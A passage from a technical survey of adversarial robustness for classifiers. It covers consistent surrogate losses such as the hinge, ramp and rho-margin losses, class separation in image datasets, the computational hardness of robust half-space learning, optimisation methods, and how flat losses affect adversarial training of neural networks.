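| A convex loss that some linear classifier brings to 0 | 30° | 0.011 |
| ρ-margin, with ρ just above ε | 0° | 0 |

Again, minimising the hinge loss maximises the average margin. Turning the weight vector to 78° raises that average from 0.109 to about 0.51 but leaves the inputs near the inner ends of the segments exposed. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues does not rule this out, because it lets the classifier be any function, whereas linear classifiers with weights of length 1 cannot reach the large scores that would bring the hinge loss to 0. For a restricted set of classifiers, the consistency proof of Awasthi and colleagues requires a robust error of 0 and a classifier in the set that attains the smallest surrogate risk any function could attain. The ρ-margin loss meets the second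 requirement here, but the ramp loss does not.

The width of the ρ-margin loss, without its non-convexity, is enough to explain its success. A convex hinge loss rescaled to reach 0 at a margin of 0.109 would also have zero risk only for the weight vector (1, 0). The convex loss in the table fails because it reaches 0 at too small a margin. Its fitted classifier has zero surrogate risk even though some of its margins are as small as 0.094, which the attacker can overcome.

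Awasthi and colleagues said the Unit Circle result contradicted the original simulations of Bao and colleagues, and traced the discrepancy to the earlier paper's miscalculation of the best possible robust error. Bao and colleagues reran their simulations for the corrigendum, and the results described above are the corrected ones. They are compatible with the Unit Circle result, since a calibrated loss can reach the best robust error on some distributions and miss it on others.

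### Are image benchmarks close to the separable case?

If the classes in real image data are more than 2ε apart, the failure of convex losses does not matter for sufficiently flexible classifiers. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. It used the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest such distance with 2ε for the commonly used attack radius.

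| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |

The classes are more than 2ε apart in all three datasets: more than three times 2ε for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only 1.5 times for SVHN. These are the smallest distances over all ten classes in each dataset, so any two classes are at least this far apart. Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of very noisy examples from their conclusion.

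*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) also reports smallest distances, of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, on subsets of 10,000 images without duplicates or corrupted images. For a dataset of traffic signs with 43 classes, the smallest distance is 0.07, which barely exceeds 0.062.

These distances are measured on samples, but consistency concerns the underlying distribution. The smallest distance can only shrink as images are added. More importantly, in high dimensions even samples from completely overlapping classes look separated. Suppose every pixel of a CIFAR-sized image is random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, and a coin flip decides the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The chance that two such images differ by less than 0.2 in all 3,072 pixel values is practically zero, so a sample of any realistic size would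 easily pass the separation test.

The better argument for separation is that people rarely disagree about the label of a clear photograph. Counts of identical images with different labels give some indirect evidence for this. The appendix of *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on efficient classification, lists none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images in CIFAR-100, 4 among 40,000 in Tiny ImageNet and 8 among 40,000 in ImageNet-1K. This suggests that the labels are fairly clean, although the counts miss mislabelled images without an exact duplicate.

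Separation also doesn't make a robust classifier easy to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to its own. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is only 78.85% accurate. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training at less than a fifth of the perturbation radius that the measured class separation would permit.

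Awasthi and colleagues suggested that convex losses may help explain why neural networks are much less accurate under attack than without one. If the image classes are more than 2ε apart, the theorem of Meunier and colleagues rules out this explanation for classifiers that can be any function and are trained on unlimited data. The gap would then have to come from limited samples, limited networks or incomplete optimisation. The choice of loss could still matter through any of these, as it did for linear classifiers on the Segments data, but the zero-margin test would not help us choose one.

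## How hard are these losses to minimise for a linear classifier?

Every guarantee for a consistent loss requires training to bring the surrogate risk close to its minimum. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, standard solvers can do this even when the inputs are adversarially perturbed. With the non-convex losses that pass the zero-margin test, the same solvers may stop at a bad classifier, and no efficient algorithm avoids this on every dataset unless P = NP. On many datasets, though, simple methods seem to find good solutions.

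### An attack leaves a convex loss convex

Let f(x) = w·x, where w is the vector of weights. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of length at most 1, so an attacker with radius ε can lower the margin by up to ε‖w‖*. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of w if the attacker's distance is Euclidean, and the sum of the absolute values of the weights if the distance is the largest change in any coordinate (ℓ∞).

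The worst margin is therefore m(w) = y w·x − ε‖w‖*, and for a non-increasing φ the attacked loss is φ(m(w)). It is convex in w whenever φ is convex. For any weight vectors u and v, and any t between 0 and 1:

1. m(tu + (1−t)v) ≥ t·m(u) + (1−t)·m(v), because m is a linear function minus a norm, and norms are convex.
2. φ(m(tu + (1−t)v)) ≤ φ(t·m(u) + (1−t)·m(v)) ≤ t·φ(m(u)) + (1−t)·φ(m(v)), first because φ never rises and then because φ is convex.

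The surrogate risk is an average of convex functions, so it is convex and each of its local minima is global. For the hinge loss and an ℓ∞ attacker, minimising it is a linear program, which solvers can handle at large scale.

Convexity also makes the separable case easy. If some linear classifier's worst margin exceeds some positive constant on every training input, multiplying its weights by a large enough number brings the attacked hinge risk to 0. Any classifier with zero attacked hinge risk resists every attack on the training set. The Segments simulation prevented this scaling by fixing the length of the weight vectors.

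The last inequality in the second step needs φ to be convex, so the proof does not cover the ρ-margin loss.

### Three points and a bad local minimum

In a small example, the inputs −2, 1 and 6 have the labels −1, +1 and −1, where the last label is a mistake. The classifier is f(x) = wx, the loss is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, and ε = 0.5. For positive w, the worst margins at the three inputs are 1.5w, 0.5w and −6.5w. For negative w, they are −2.5|w|, −1.5|w| and 5.5|w|.

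| Weight w | ρ-margin risk | Hinge risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.667 | 2.000 |
| −2/11 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.750 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.667 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 4.667 |

The smallest ρ-margin risk is 1/3. Every w of 2 or more achieves it, and these classifiers are wrong only on the mislabelled input. But the risk is also flat, at 2/3, for every w of −2/11 or less. These values of w are local minima but not global ones, and gradient descent started there does not move. Gradient descent reaches the global minimum from any positive w, but from any negative w it ends at a risk of 2/3.

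The hinge risk has a single minimum, at w = −2/11, which any convex solver will find. That classifier is wrong on both correctly labelled inputs and right only on the mislabelled one, because the hinge loss on the mislabelled input, at 6, grows by 6.5 for each unit of positive weight. The ρ-margin problem has a good solution, but an algorithm can miss it.

### What the hardness theorems rule out

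The literature on computational hardness usually calls a linear classifier a half-space, because it splits the inputs into two half-spaces. A monomial is a rule such as "feature 3 is present and feature 7 is absent", and every monomial is also a half-space. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves the strongest result without an attacker. For any constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a half-space that is right on a fraction 1/2 + δ of the examples, even when some monomial is right on a fraction 1 − δ.

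With δ = 0.01, this means that even when a simple rule is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a half-space that is right on 51%. One of the two constant classifiers is always right on at least 50%, so the result can't be much stronger. The first hardness results were much weaker. Amaldi and Kann, for instance, showed only that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 261/262 of the best half-space's accuracy. Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman with other co-authors, later proved that even a factor of 1/2 + δ is NP-hard to achieve. The 2010 theorem shows that the problem stays this hard when a monomial, a much simpler rule than a general half-space, fits almost all the examples.

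The theorem is about the 0-1 error, but it carries over to the ρ-margin loss if the weights can be arbitrarily large. On a finite dataset, scaling up the weights pushes every positive margin past ρ, so the smallest ρ-margin risk equals the smallest error of any half-space. The ρ-margin loss is also never below the 0-1 loss. An algorithm that always came within 0.1 of the smallest ρ-margin risk would therefore find a half-space that classifies at least 89% of the examples correctly in the δ = 0.01 case, which is NP-hard.

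This result concerns the worst-case dataset, so it doesn't rule out fast algorithms for data with random label errors, which Feldman and colleagues note exist. It also doesn't cover algorithms that output something other than a half-space.

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies proper learners, which are algorithms that must output a half-space. Inputs are scaled to length at most 1, and label errors can be arbitrary. For an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.5 or less, the paper shows that no polynomial-time proper learner can guarantee a robust error within any constant factor of the best half-space's, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

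The problem becomes easier if the learner's half-space only has to resist attacks up to radius 0.9ε, with robust error at most 1.1 times that of the best half-space at radius ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm for this version. Against a Euclidean attacker, its running time is 2^(O(1/ε²)) times a polynomial in the dimension d and the inverse of the permitted estimation error. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the first factor becomes d^(O(1/ε²)). For ε = 0.031 and d = 3,072, the values for CIFAR-10, 1/ε² is about 1,040, so the ℓ∞ bound is useless. At ε = 0.3, 1/ε² is about 11.

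Their algorithm runs an older method that uses no surrogate loss. The method learns from one example at a time and provably makes at most M mistakes if some half-space correctly classifies all the examples it sees with the required margin.

1. Train the method on the examples collected so far, starting with none.
2. Find all training examples that the resulting half-space gets wrong or classifies with too small a margin.
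3. With probability 1/2, stop and output this half-space. Otherwise pick one of these examples at random, add it to the collection and go back to the first step.

If the current half-space is not good enough, it fails on more examples than the best half-space does, so a random pick from its failures has some chance of being an example that the best half-space gets right. If every pick in a run is of this kind, the run must end within M additions. Such runs are rare, and the running time comes from repeating the procedure until one occurs.

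For ℓ∞ attackers, a much faster proper learner probably does not exist. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, for some small constant reduction in radius and an approximation factor of 1.5, the exponent of d in the running time must grow like 1/ε². Their proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that even approximate solutions to the logic problem 3SAT take exponential time. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a nearly matching limit for Euclidean attackers.

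These limits don't rule out much faster learners that output other kinds of classifier or are designed for particular distributions. Polynomial-time proper learners already exist for the case where some half-space has a robust error of 0.

### Why consistency survives these theorems

Consistency applies only if the excess surrogate risk tends to 0. The hardness theorems concern how much computation it takes to get it there, so a loss can be both consistent and hard to minimise.

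Unless P = NP, no convex loss can have a bound for half-spaces like the one for the ρ-margin loss, with excess error at most a constant times excess surrogate risk on every distribution. Minimising such a loss would be an efficient way to find a nearly optimal half-space, which the theorem of Feldman and colleagues rules out under the same assumption.

The consistency theorems also compare a classifier with all functions, not just with half-spaces. Minimising the number of robust mistakes on a finite sample is easy when any function is allowed. If we connect every two training inputs that have opposite labels and are at most 2ε apart, a classifier can be robust at every input in a set exactly when no two of them are connected. The smallest number of robust mistakes is therefore the smallest number of inputs whose removal leaves no connections. With two labels, algorithms for matching problems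 compute this number in polynomial time, so the computational hardness comes from requiring a half-space. The solution over all functions is of little use by itself, because it does not determine how to label inputs far from the sample.

### Subtracting one hinge from another

The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 is the difference of two hinge functions:

φ(α) = max(0, 1−α) − max(0, −α).

The second hinge cancels the slope of the first to the left of 0, so the loss is flat there. Under attack, we replace α with the worst-case margin m(w). Both hinges are then convex in w, by the proof above, so the surrogate risk is a difference of two convex functions. The concave-convex procedure minimises such functions iteratively.

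1. Minimise the risk of the first hinge alone, which is ordinary hinge training.
2. Mark every training example whose worst margin is negative.
3. Replace the second hinge by its tangent at the current weights. For unmarked examples this is 0. For marked examples it cancels the pull of the first hinge, at least near the current weights.
4. Minimise the resulting convex function and mark the examples again. Stop when the marks no longer change.

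No round can increase the ρ-margin risk. A tangent to a convex function lies on or below it, so subtracting the tangent instead of the function gives an upper bound on the risk that equals it at the current weights. Lowering this bound from its value there therefore lowers the risk by at least as much. Without an attacker, the procedure must also end, because there are only finitely many ways to mark the examples.

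The procedure may still end at the wrong classifier. In the three-point example, the first step gives w = −2/11 and marks the inputs −2 and 1. The next round ignores these two correctly labelled examples and keeps the mislabelled one, and w = −2/11 is still a minimum.

Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, used this procedure to train support vector machines with a ramp loss and no attacker. Their kernel made the classifier linear in transformed features instead of the raw inputs. The trained classifier is a weighted combination of some training examples, the support vectors, and having more of them makes training and prediction slower. The hinge loss makes every misclassified example a support vector, whereas the ramp loss excludes the badly misclassified ones.

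| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, hinge | Test error, ramp | Support vectors, hinge | Support vectors, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 4,000 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 983 | 865 |
| Banana | 4,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1,029 | 891 |
| USPS digits, 0 vs rest, 10% label noise | 7,329 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3,317 | 601 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 15.1% | 15.0% | 11,347 | 4,588 |

When it started from the full hinge solution, the whole procedure took less than twice as long as hinge training. Collobert and colleagues then started from a hinge classifier trained on a third of the data for USPS and a tenth for Adult. This made ramp training more than twice as fast as hinge training on USPS and more than four times as fast on Adult, with similar accuracy.

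So non-convexity need not make training slow, but the ramp loss barely improved accuracy, even with 10% label noise. The experiments did not measure robust error, so they do not show whether the ramp loss would have done better under attack.

### Integer programming

We can find the global minimum, and prove that it is global, by giving each training example a variable z that is either 0 or 1. If z = 1, the example has a loss of 1 whatever its margin. If z = 0, its worst margin must be at least 1 − ξ, and its loss is ξ, a number between 0 and 1. We then minimise the sum of all z and ξ. Once every z is fixed, the remaining problem is convex, even under attack, because the constraint on the worst margin is convex in w.

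With 500 examples there are about 3 × 10^150 ways to choose the z values, so a solver can't try them all. It first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a convex problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the true one. It then fixes one z at 0 and at 1 in turn, computes a new lower bound for each case, and discards any case whose bound is higher than the objective value of the best classifier found so far.

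Brooks (2011), in *Support vector machines with the ramp loss and the hard margin loss*, solved such programs for the case without an attacker and proved optimality for datasets of up to 500 examples. With a linear kernel, the ramp loss outperformed the hinge loss on data with outliers. Proving a solution optimal takes far more computation than finding a good one, so heuristics scale to larger datasets. Carrizosa, Nogales-Gómez and Romero Morales, in *Heuristic Approaches for Support Vector Machines with the Ramp Loss*, propose one heuristic that solves the relaxed problem with fractional z and another that trains an ordinary support vector machine on a smaller dataset selected by an integer program. They report that these handle much larger datasets than earlier work did.

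The hard-margin loss is 1 for every example with a margin below 1 and 0 for all others. An example with margin 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖* from the boundary, so if we limit ‖w‖* to 1/ε, every example with zero loss resists an attacker of radius ε (apart from ties at exactly that distance). Minimising the hard-margin loss under this limit therefore minimises the robust error directly, without a surrogate. Large problems are again hard to solve. *Support Vector Machines with the Hard-Margin Loss* (2022) reports that exact algorithms scale poorly and heuristics do not consistently find good solutions, and proposes new integer-programming techniques to improve on them.

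### Descent from a convex starting point

The cheapest method is gradient descent on the non-convex loss itself, starting from the solution of a convex problem.

1. Minimise the attacked hinge risk to get starting weights.
2. Run gradient descent on the ρ-margin risk from there. Only examples whose worst margin lies between 0 and ρ contribute a gradient.
3. Repeat from several random starting points, and keep the classifier with the lowest ρ-margin risk.

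The last step matters because the convex start can itself leave the optimiser stuck. In the three-point example, the convex start puts w exactly at the edge of the bad plateau, whereas a random start has a good chance of making w positive.

Smoothing the corners of the loss makes it differentiable but leaves it almost flat on the plateaus. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) uses a smoothed ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 and a smoothing parameter of 0.05. The slope of this loss at a margin of −1 is about two billionths.

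In the twonorm and advnorm experiments of Bao and colleagues, plain gradient descent on a ramp loss did reach the best robust error.

### A different attacker leads to the same loss

Ho-Nguyen and Wright arrived at the ρ-margin loss, which they call the ramp loss, without looking for a surrogate. Their attacker can move inputs by an average distance of at most r over the whole distribution, so it can move a few inputs far and leave the others unchanged.

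Suppose four equally likely inputs are classified correctly, at distances 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2 from the boundary, and the attacker's budget is r = 0.1. Moving the first input to the boundary uses 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of the budget. Moving the second would use 0.1, but only 0.075 is left, so the attacker moves three quarters of that input's mass. The worst-case error is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. An attacker who could instead move every input by up to 0.1 would cause an error of only 0.25.

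In general the attacker takes the inputs closest to the boundary first. If d is the distance of an input from the boundary, or 0 if the classifier gets it wrong, the worst-case error is the smallest value, over t > 0, of

r·t + average of max(0, 1 − t·d).

In the example the best t is 2.5, and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.1875 again. For a linear classifier, d is the margin divided by ‖w‖*, or 0 if the margin is negative. Ho-Nguyen and Wright rescale the weights so that ‖w‖* = t. Then t·d is simply the margin, and finding the best linear classifier against this attacker means minimising

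r·‖w‖* + average ρ-margin loss of the unattacked inputs, with ρ = 1.

So a linear classifier trained with the ρ-margin loss and an ordinary penalty on its weights is exactly the best defence against this attacker. The same training also bounds the robust error under the usual attacker. The slope of the loss is never steeper than −1, so lowering every margin by ε‖w‖* adds at most ε‖w‖* to the loss. With r = ε, the penalised objective is therefore an upper bound on the attacked ρ-margin risk, which is an upper bound on the robust error.

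The choice of r changes which classifier is best. On a finite training set of n equally weighted examples, if r is below g/n, the best classifier has the fewest errors and, among classifiers with that few errors, the largest distance g between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified input. With n = 10,000 and g = 0.1, this threshold is 0.00001. For larger r, the best classifier maximises the average distance to the boundary over the fraction of inputs nearest to it, counting errors as distance 0.

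### When descent finds the global minimum

Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested whether descent methods get stuck. They drew inputs from a round normal distribution, a stretched normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, and labelled each input by the sign of its first coordinate. For each combination of distribution, dimension and sample size, they generated 10 datasets and minimised the smoothed loss, plus a small penalty on the squared length of w, from 20 random starting points. The table gives the smallest sample size at which all 20 runs gave the same result on each of the 10 datasets.

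| Distribution | 5 dimensions | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, round | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Normal, stretched | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Laplace | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

The sample sizes doubled from one test to the next, so the true thresholds could be as low as half the values found. With smaller samples, the runs sometimes ended at different classifiers. Agreement between runs is good evidence of a single minimum but does not prove it. The pattern is still reassuring, because the necessary sample size grows only roughly in proportion to the dimension.

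They also corrupted 5%, 10% or 15% of the training examples by changing a positive label to negative and moving the input further into the positive side, like the input 6 in the three-point example. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 training examples, the hinge classifier's error on clean test data rose sharply with the corruption, while the ramp classifier's error was much more stable. The ramp classifier also kept the inputs nearest its boundary at least as far away as the hinge classifier did. These results are evidence about corrupted training data more than about attacks on a finished classifier.

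For one class of distributions, descent provably cannot get stuck away from the global minimum. Suppose the inputs have a spherically symmetric density around the origin, the label is always the sign of w*·x for some vector w*, and the classifier has weights w and no intercept. Then the ρ-margin risk plus a squared penalty on w has exactly one stationary point, which is the global minimum and a positive multiple of w*.

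The proof uses the gradient. At a stationary point, the penalty's pull towards 0 must balance the pull of the examples on the sloping part of the loss, so the average of y·x over those examples must point along w. If w is not a multiple of w*, these examples fill a strip that the true boundary cuts at an angle. Part of the strip is symmetric around w and pulls along it, but the rest lies entirely to one side, so the total pull is not along w. A stationary point must therefore be a multiple of w*. It cannot be a negative multiple, because the pull always has a positive component along w*, and it cannot be 0, because the risk there falls in the direction of w*.

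This theorem covers only easy data. By symmetry, the hinge loss with the same penalty is also minimised at a positive multiple of w*, so on this data minimising that convex loss gives the same boundary without the risk of a bad local minimum. A landscape result for data on which the hinge loss fails would be much more useful.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright informally discuss a first step in that direction, random label errors. If each label is wrong with the same probability below 1/2, the risk is a weighted average of the clean risk for w* and the clean risk for −w*, with more weight on the first. This creates a second stationary point at a negative multiple of w*. In one dimension it is a bad local minimum like the one in the three-point example, but in two or more dimensions it is only a saddle point, because turning w towards w* in any direction lowers the risk. Gradient descent from a random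 start almost never ends at a saddle point.

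## Do they train neural networks well, and has practice adopted them?

With a linear classifier, a convex loss makes training a convex problem, even under attack. This doesn't hold for a neural network, because its scores are not a linear function of its weights. For example, suppose the network f(x) = u·v·x has two weights, u and v, and is trained on a single input x = 1 with label +1. The logistic loss is 0.313 at both u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, but 0.693 at their midpoint, u = v = 0, so it is not convex in the weights. Training a network is therefore a non-convex problem whatever the loss, and the practical difference between a bounded loss and a convex one is in their gradients.

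### How much each input counts

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For a margin loss, the gradient at an attacked input x′ with margin m is

φ′(m) · y · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x′) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The loss affects only the first factor, φ′(m), which determines how heavily the input counts in the update. The table gives the size of this slope for five losses.

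| Margin | Logistic | Hinge | ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | Shifted ramp, τ = 0.5 | Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| −0.25 | 0.562 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

At a margin of −4, the slope of the logistic loss is about 148 times that of the shifted sigmoid. The ρ-margin loss has a slope of 0 on misclassified inputs, so they have no effect on the weights. This is called saturation, and an attack makes it worse. Suppose an untrained network gives scores between −0.1 and 0.1, and the attacker can change any score by 0.2. Every worst-case margin is then −0.1 or lower, so every input has a ρ-margin loss of 1 with a slope of 0, and training never starts. We would have to begin with another loss or a weaker attack and switch later.

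The problem continues after the start of training. A little more training could make an input with a margin of 0.3 and a worst margin of −0.2 robust, but that input has no effect on the ρ-margin gradient. Much work on adversarial training does the opposite and emphasises vulnerable inputs. For example, Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, regularise the inputs most vulnerable to attack more heavily, and report better results than with existing methods.

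A shifted ramp with τ = 0.5 still has a slope for mistakes with margins down to −0.5, but its guarantee is looser than that of a ramp with a larger shift. The shifted sigmoid has the same trade-off. Raising τ from 1 to 5 tightens Frank's bound but lowers the slope at margin 0 from 0.197 to 0.007, so an untrained network would start on the flat part of the curve.

### Consistency does not require a flat loss

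The zero-margin condition C*(1/2) < φ(0) holds exactly when, for some distance a,

φ(0) − φ(a) > φ(−a) − φ(0).

The loss must fall more between margins 0 and a than between −a and 0. A consistent loss therefore has to weight narrow successes more heavily than equally narrow mistakes, at least on average over some range of margins, but it can still give mistakes some weight.

For example, adding c·max(0, −α) to the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 makes the loss grow by c for each unit the margin falls below 0. With c = 1, this is the hinge loss. At even odds, the best scores are 1 and −1, with an expected loss of (1 + c)/2. This is less than φ(0) = 1 for every c below 1, so the loss passes the test for those values. With c = 0.5, the loss has a slope of −0.5 at every misclassified input, however wrong the score is, and Frank's bound holds with a constant of 10.5.

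So the theory does not require saturation, which is a property of the ramp and sigmoid losses that theorists have usually picked as examples. A loss with c = 0.5 does give up a flat loss's protection against outliers, since a badly mislabelled input can again influence the weights without limit. The papers on adversarial consistency do not seem to include experiments that train a network with such a loss.

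### When the attack follows the same gradient

Adversarial training alternates between finding a bad perturbation of each input and updating the weights on the perturbed inputs. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, which *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) uses to prove guarantees for adversarial training. These guarantees are better for a non-convex sigmoidal loss than for convex losses. The paper notes that finding the worst perturbation for a neural network can be very difficult, which is why such guarantees are rare for networks.

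The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

1. Start at the input or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and take a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If the new point is outside the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, often 10 during training.

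The gradient in the second step also contains the factor φ′(m), so a flat loss can stop the attack. Suppose an input has a margin of 1.5, but somewhere in the ball the margin falls to −0.5. With the ρ-margin loss and ρ = 1, both the loss and its slope are 0 at the input, so an attack that starts there doesn't move. Training then uses a loss of 0 when the worst loss in the ball is 1, and the input contributes no gradient to correct the mistake. A random start helps only if it lands where the margin is below 1.

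The shifted sigmoid is never exactly flat. When the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, PGD normally uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so a tiny gradient gives the same step as a large one. The attack fails only when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to 0.

A simple remedy is to run the attack on the margin instead of the loss. The lowest margin in the ball gives the highest loss, so the attacker can minimise y·f(x′) directly, which removes the factor φ′(m) from the attack's gradient. The trainer then evaluates the loss at the point found. This adds no computation and works for every loss in the consistency theorem. However, the weight update still contains φ′(m), so the remedy solves only half of the problem.

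Saturation also matters when we measure robustness. A weak attack overstates any network's robust accuracy, and a network trained with a flat loss may be especially hard to attack by following the gradient of that loss. Researchers therefore commonly use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Three follow gradients of different functions of the scores, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the network's outputs.

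### Bounded losses on networks without an attacker

The closest thing to a direct test comes from ordinary image classification. In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They compared five losses that depend only on p, the probability the network gives to the right class. Cross-entropy is the multi-class logistic loss. The bounded loss 1 − p is the mean absolute error, which equals the unshifted sigmoid loss when there are two classes and the margin is the difference between their scores.

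An untrained network gives every class about the same probability, so p is about 1/10 on CIFAR-10 and 1/100 on CIFAR-100. The table also lists the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the correct class's score at these values of p. The accuracies are averages over three runs, using the best of three initial learning rates for each loss.

| Loss | Starting gradient, 10 classes | Starting gradient, 100 classes | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
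|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p − 1 (sum-exponential) | 9 | 99 | 87.4% | 57.9% |
| 2(1/√p − 1) | 2.8 | 9.9 | 90.3% | 65.5% |
| −ln p (cross-entropy) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| 2(1 − √p) (generalised cross-entropy) | 0.28 | 0.099 | 92.0% | 69.9% |
| 1 − p (mean absolute error) | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 90.4% | 9.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the mean absolute error is only 2 points less accurate than one trained with cross-entropy, but on CIFAR-100 it hardly learns. Its gradient at the start of training there is 100 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. A larger learning rate doesn't fix this, because the gradient depends on p, the probability that the network gives the correct class. The gradient is 25 times larger for an input with p = 1/2 than for one with p = 1/100, so the few inputs that the network learns first dominate the updates.

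Mao and colleagues offer other explanations. They prove a bound on the excess error of each loss, and for the mean absolute error the constant in the bound grows in proportion to the number of classes. This fits the ranking, but such a bound is informative only for classifiers whose surrogate risk is near its minimum, and a network with 9% accuracy is far from that. They also observe that the mean absolute error is hard to optimise, as Zhang and Sabuncu had reported in 2018, and suggest that it is not smooth because it is an absolute difference. But p never exceeds 1, so the difference never changes sign, and the loss is just 1 − p, which is a smooth function of the scores. It is hard to optimise because it is flat.

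Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed for training with noisy labels, gives more encouraging results. The loss never exceeds 2, yet networks trained with it come within about 1 point of those trained with cross-entropy on both datasets. So a network can learn well with a bounded loss if the loss is not too flat where training starts.

The two-class form of generalised cross-entropy fails the zero-margin test because its expected loss at even odds, 2 − √p − √(1−p), is lowest at p = 1/2, a margin of 0. For very large scores this expected loss tends to 1 whatever the shift, so a shifted version passes if its loss at margin 0 is above 1. After a shift of τ, the loss at margin 0 is 2(1 − 1/√(1 + e^τ)), which is above 1 when τ is above ln 3, or about 1.1. With τ = 1.2, the slope at margin −4 is 0.074, about 11 times that of the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1. Nobody seems to have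 tested this loss under attack, but it looks like a better candidate for networks than the ρ-margin loss.

The 0-1 loss is the extreme case of saturation. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradient descent cannot minimise it. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) nevertheless trains networks on it, but they have one hidden layer of 20 nodes and are much smaller than the image classifiers above. Each prediction is a majority vote over 100 runs with different random seeds.

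### What the theorists trained instead

Theory suggested that bounded losses would work well for neural networks. In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues showed that, for networks with one hidden layer, no convex loss is calibrated under attack but the ρ-margin loss is. They concluded that ramp-like losses may therefore be good surrogates. Frank and Niles-Weed wrote that one would expect minimising the ρ-margin risk under attack to reduce the robust error effectively. Their bound supports this for a classifier that reaches a low surrogate risk, but it doesn't show how to reach one.

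When members of the same research group trained large networks in 2023, they replaced the ρ-margin loss with something easier to optimise. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, start from the fact that the ρ-margin loss changes by at most 1/ρ for each unit of margin. If m(x) is the margin at the input and m* is the worst margin in the ball, then for any ν of at least 1/ρ,

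worst loss ≤ φ(m(x)) + ν·(m(x) − m*).

They then replace φ in the first term with a convex upper bound, such as log₂(1 + e^(−α/ρ)). This smoothed loss has a useful gradient for every misclassified input. With ρ = ν = 1, an input with margin −4 and worst margin −5 has a ρ-margin loss of 1 and a smoothed loss of about 6.8. The smoothed loss also penalises harmless changes in margin. For example, an input with margin 10 and worst margin 7.5 has a ρ-margin loss of 0 but a smoothed loss of 2.5.

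The guarantee for the smoothed loss bounds the excess robust error by the smoothed risk of the classifier minus the smallest *ρ-margin* risk, but this difference need not tend to 0 when training minimises the smoothed risk. In the uniform-ball example at even odds, the convex first term averages at least 1, and a score of 0 everywhere achieves 1, so the smallest smoothed risk is 1. The classifiers with scores of 1/n at the centre and −1/n elsewhere have a smoothed risk of at most log₂(1 + e^(1/n)) + 2ν/n, which also tends to 1, but their robust error stays at 1, above the minimum of 1/2. The smoothed loss therefore has better gradients than the ρ-margin loss but lacks the property that made the ρ-margin loss attractive, adversarial consistency over all functions.

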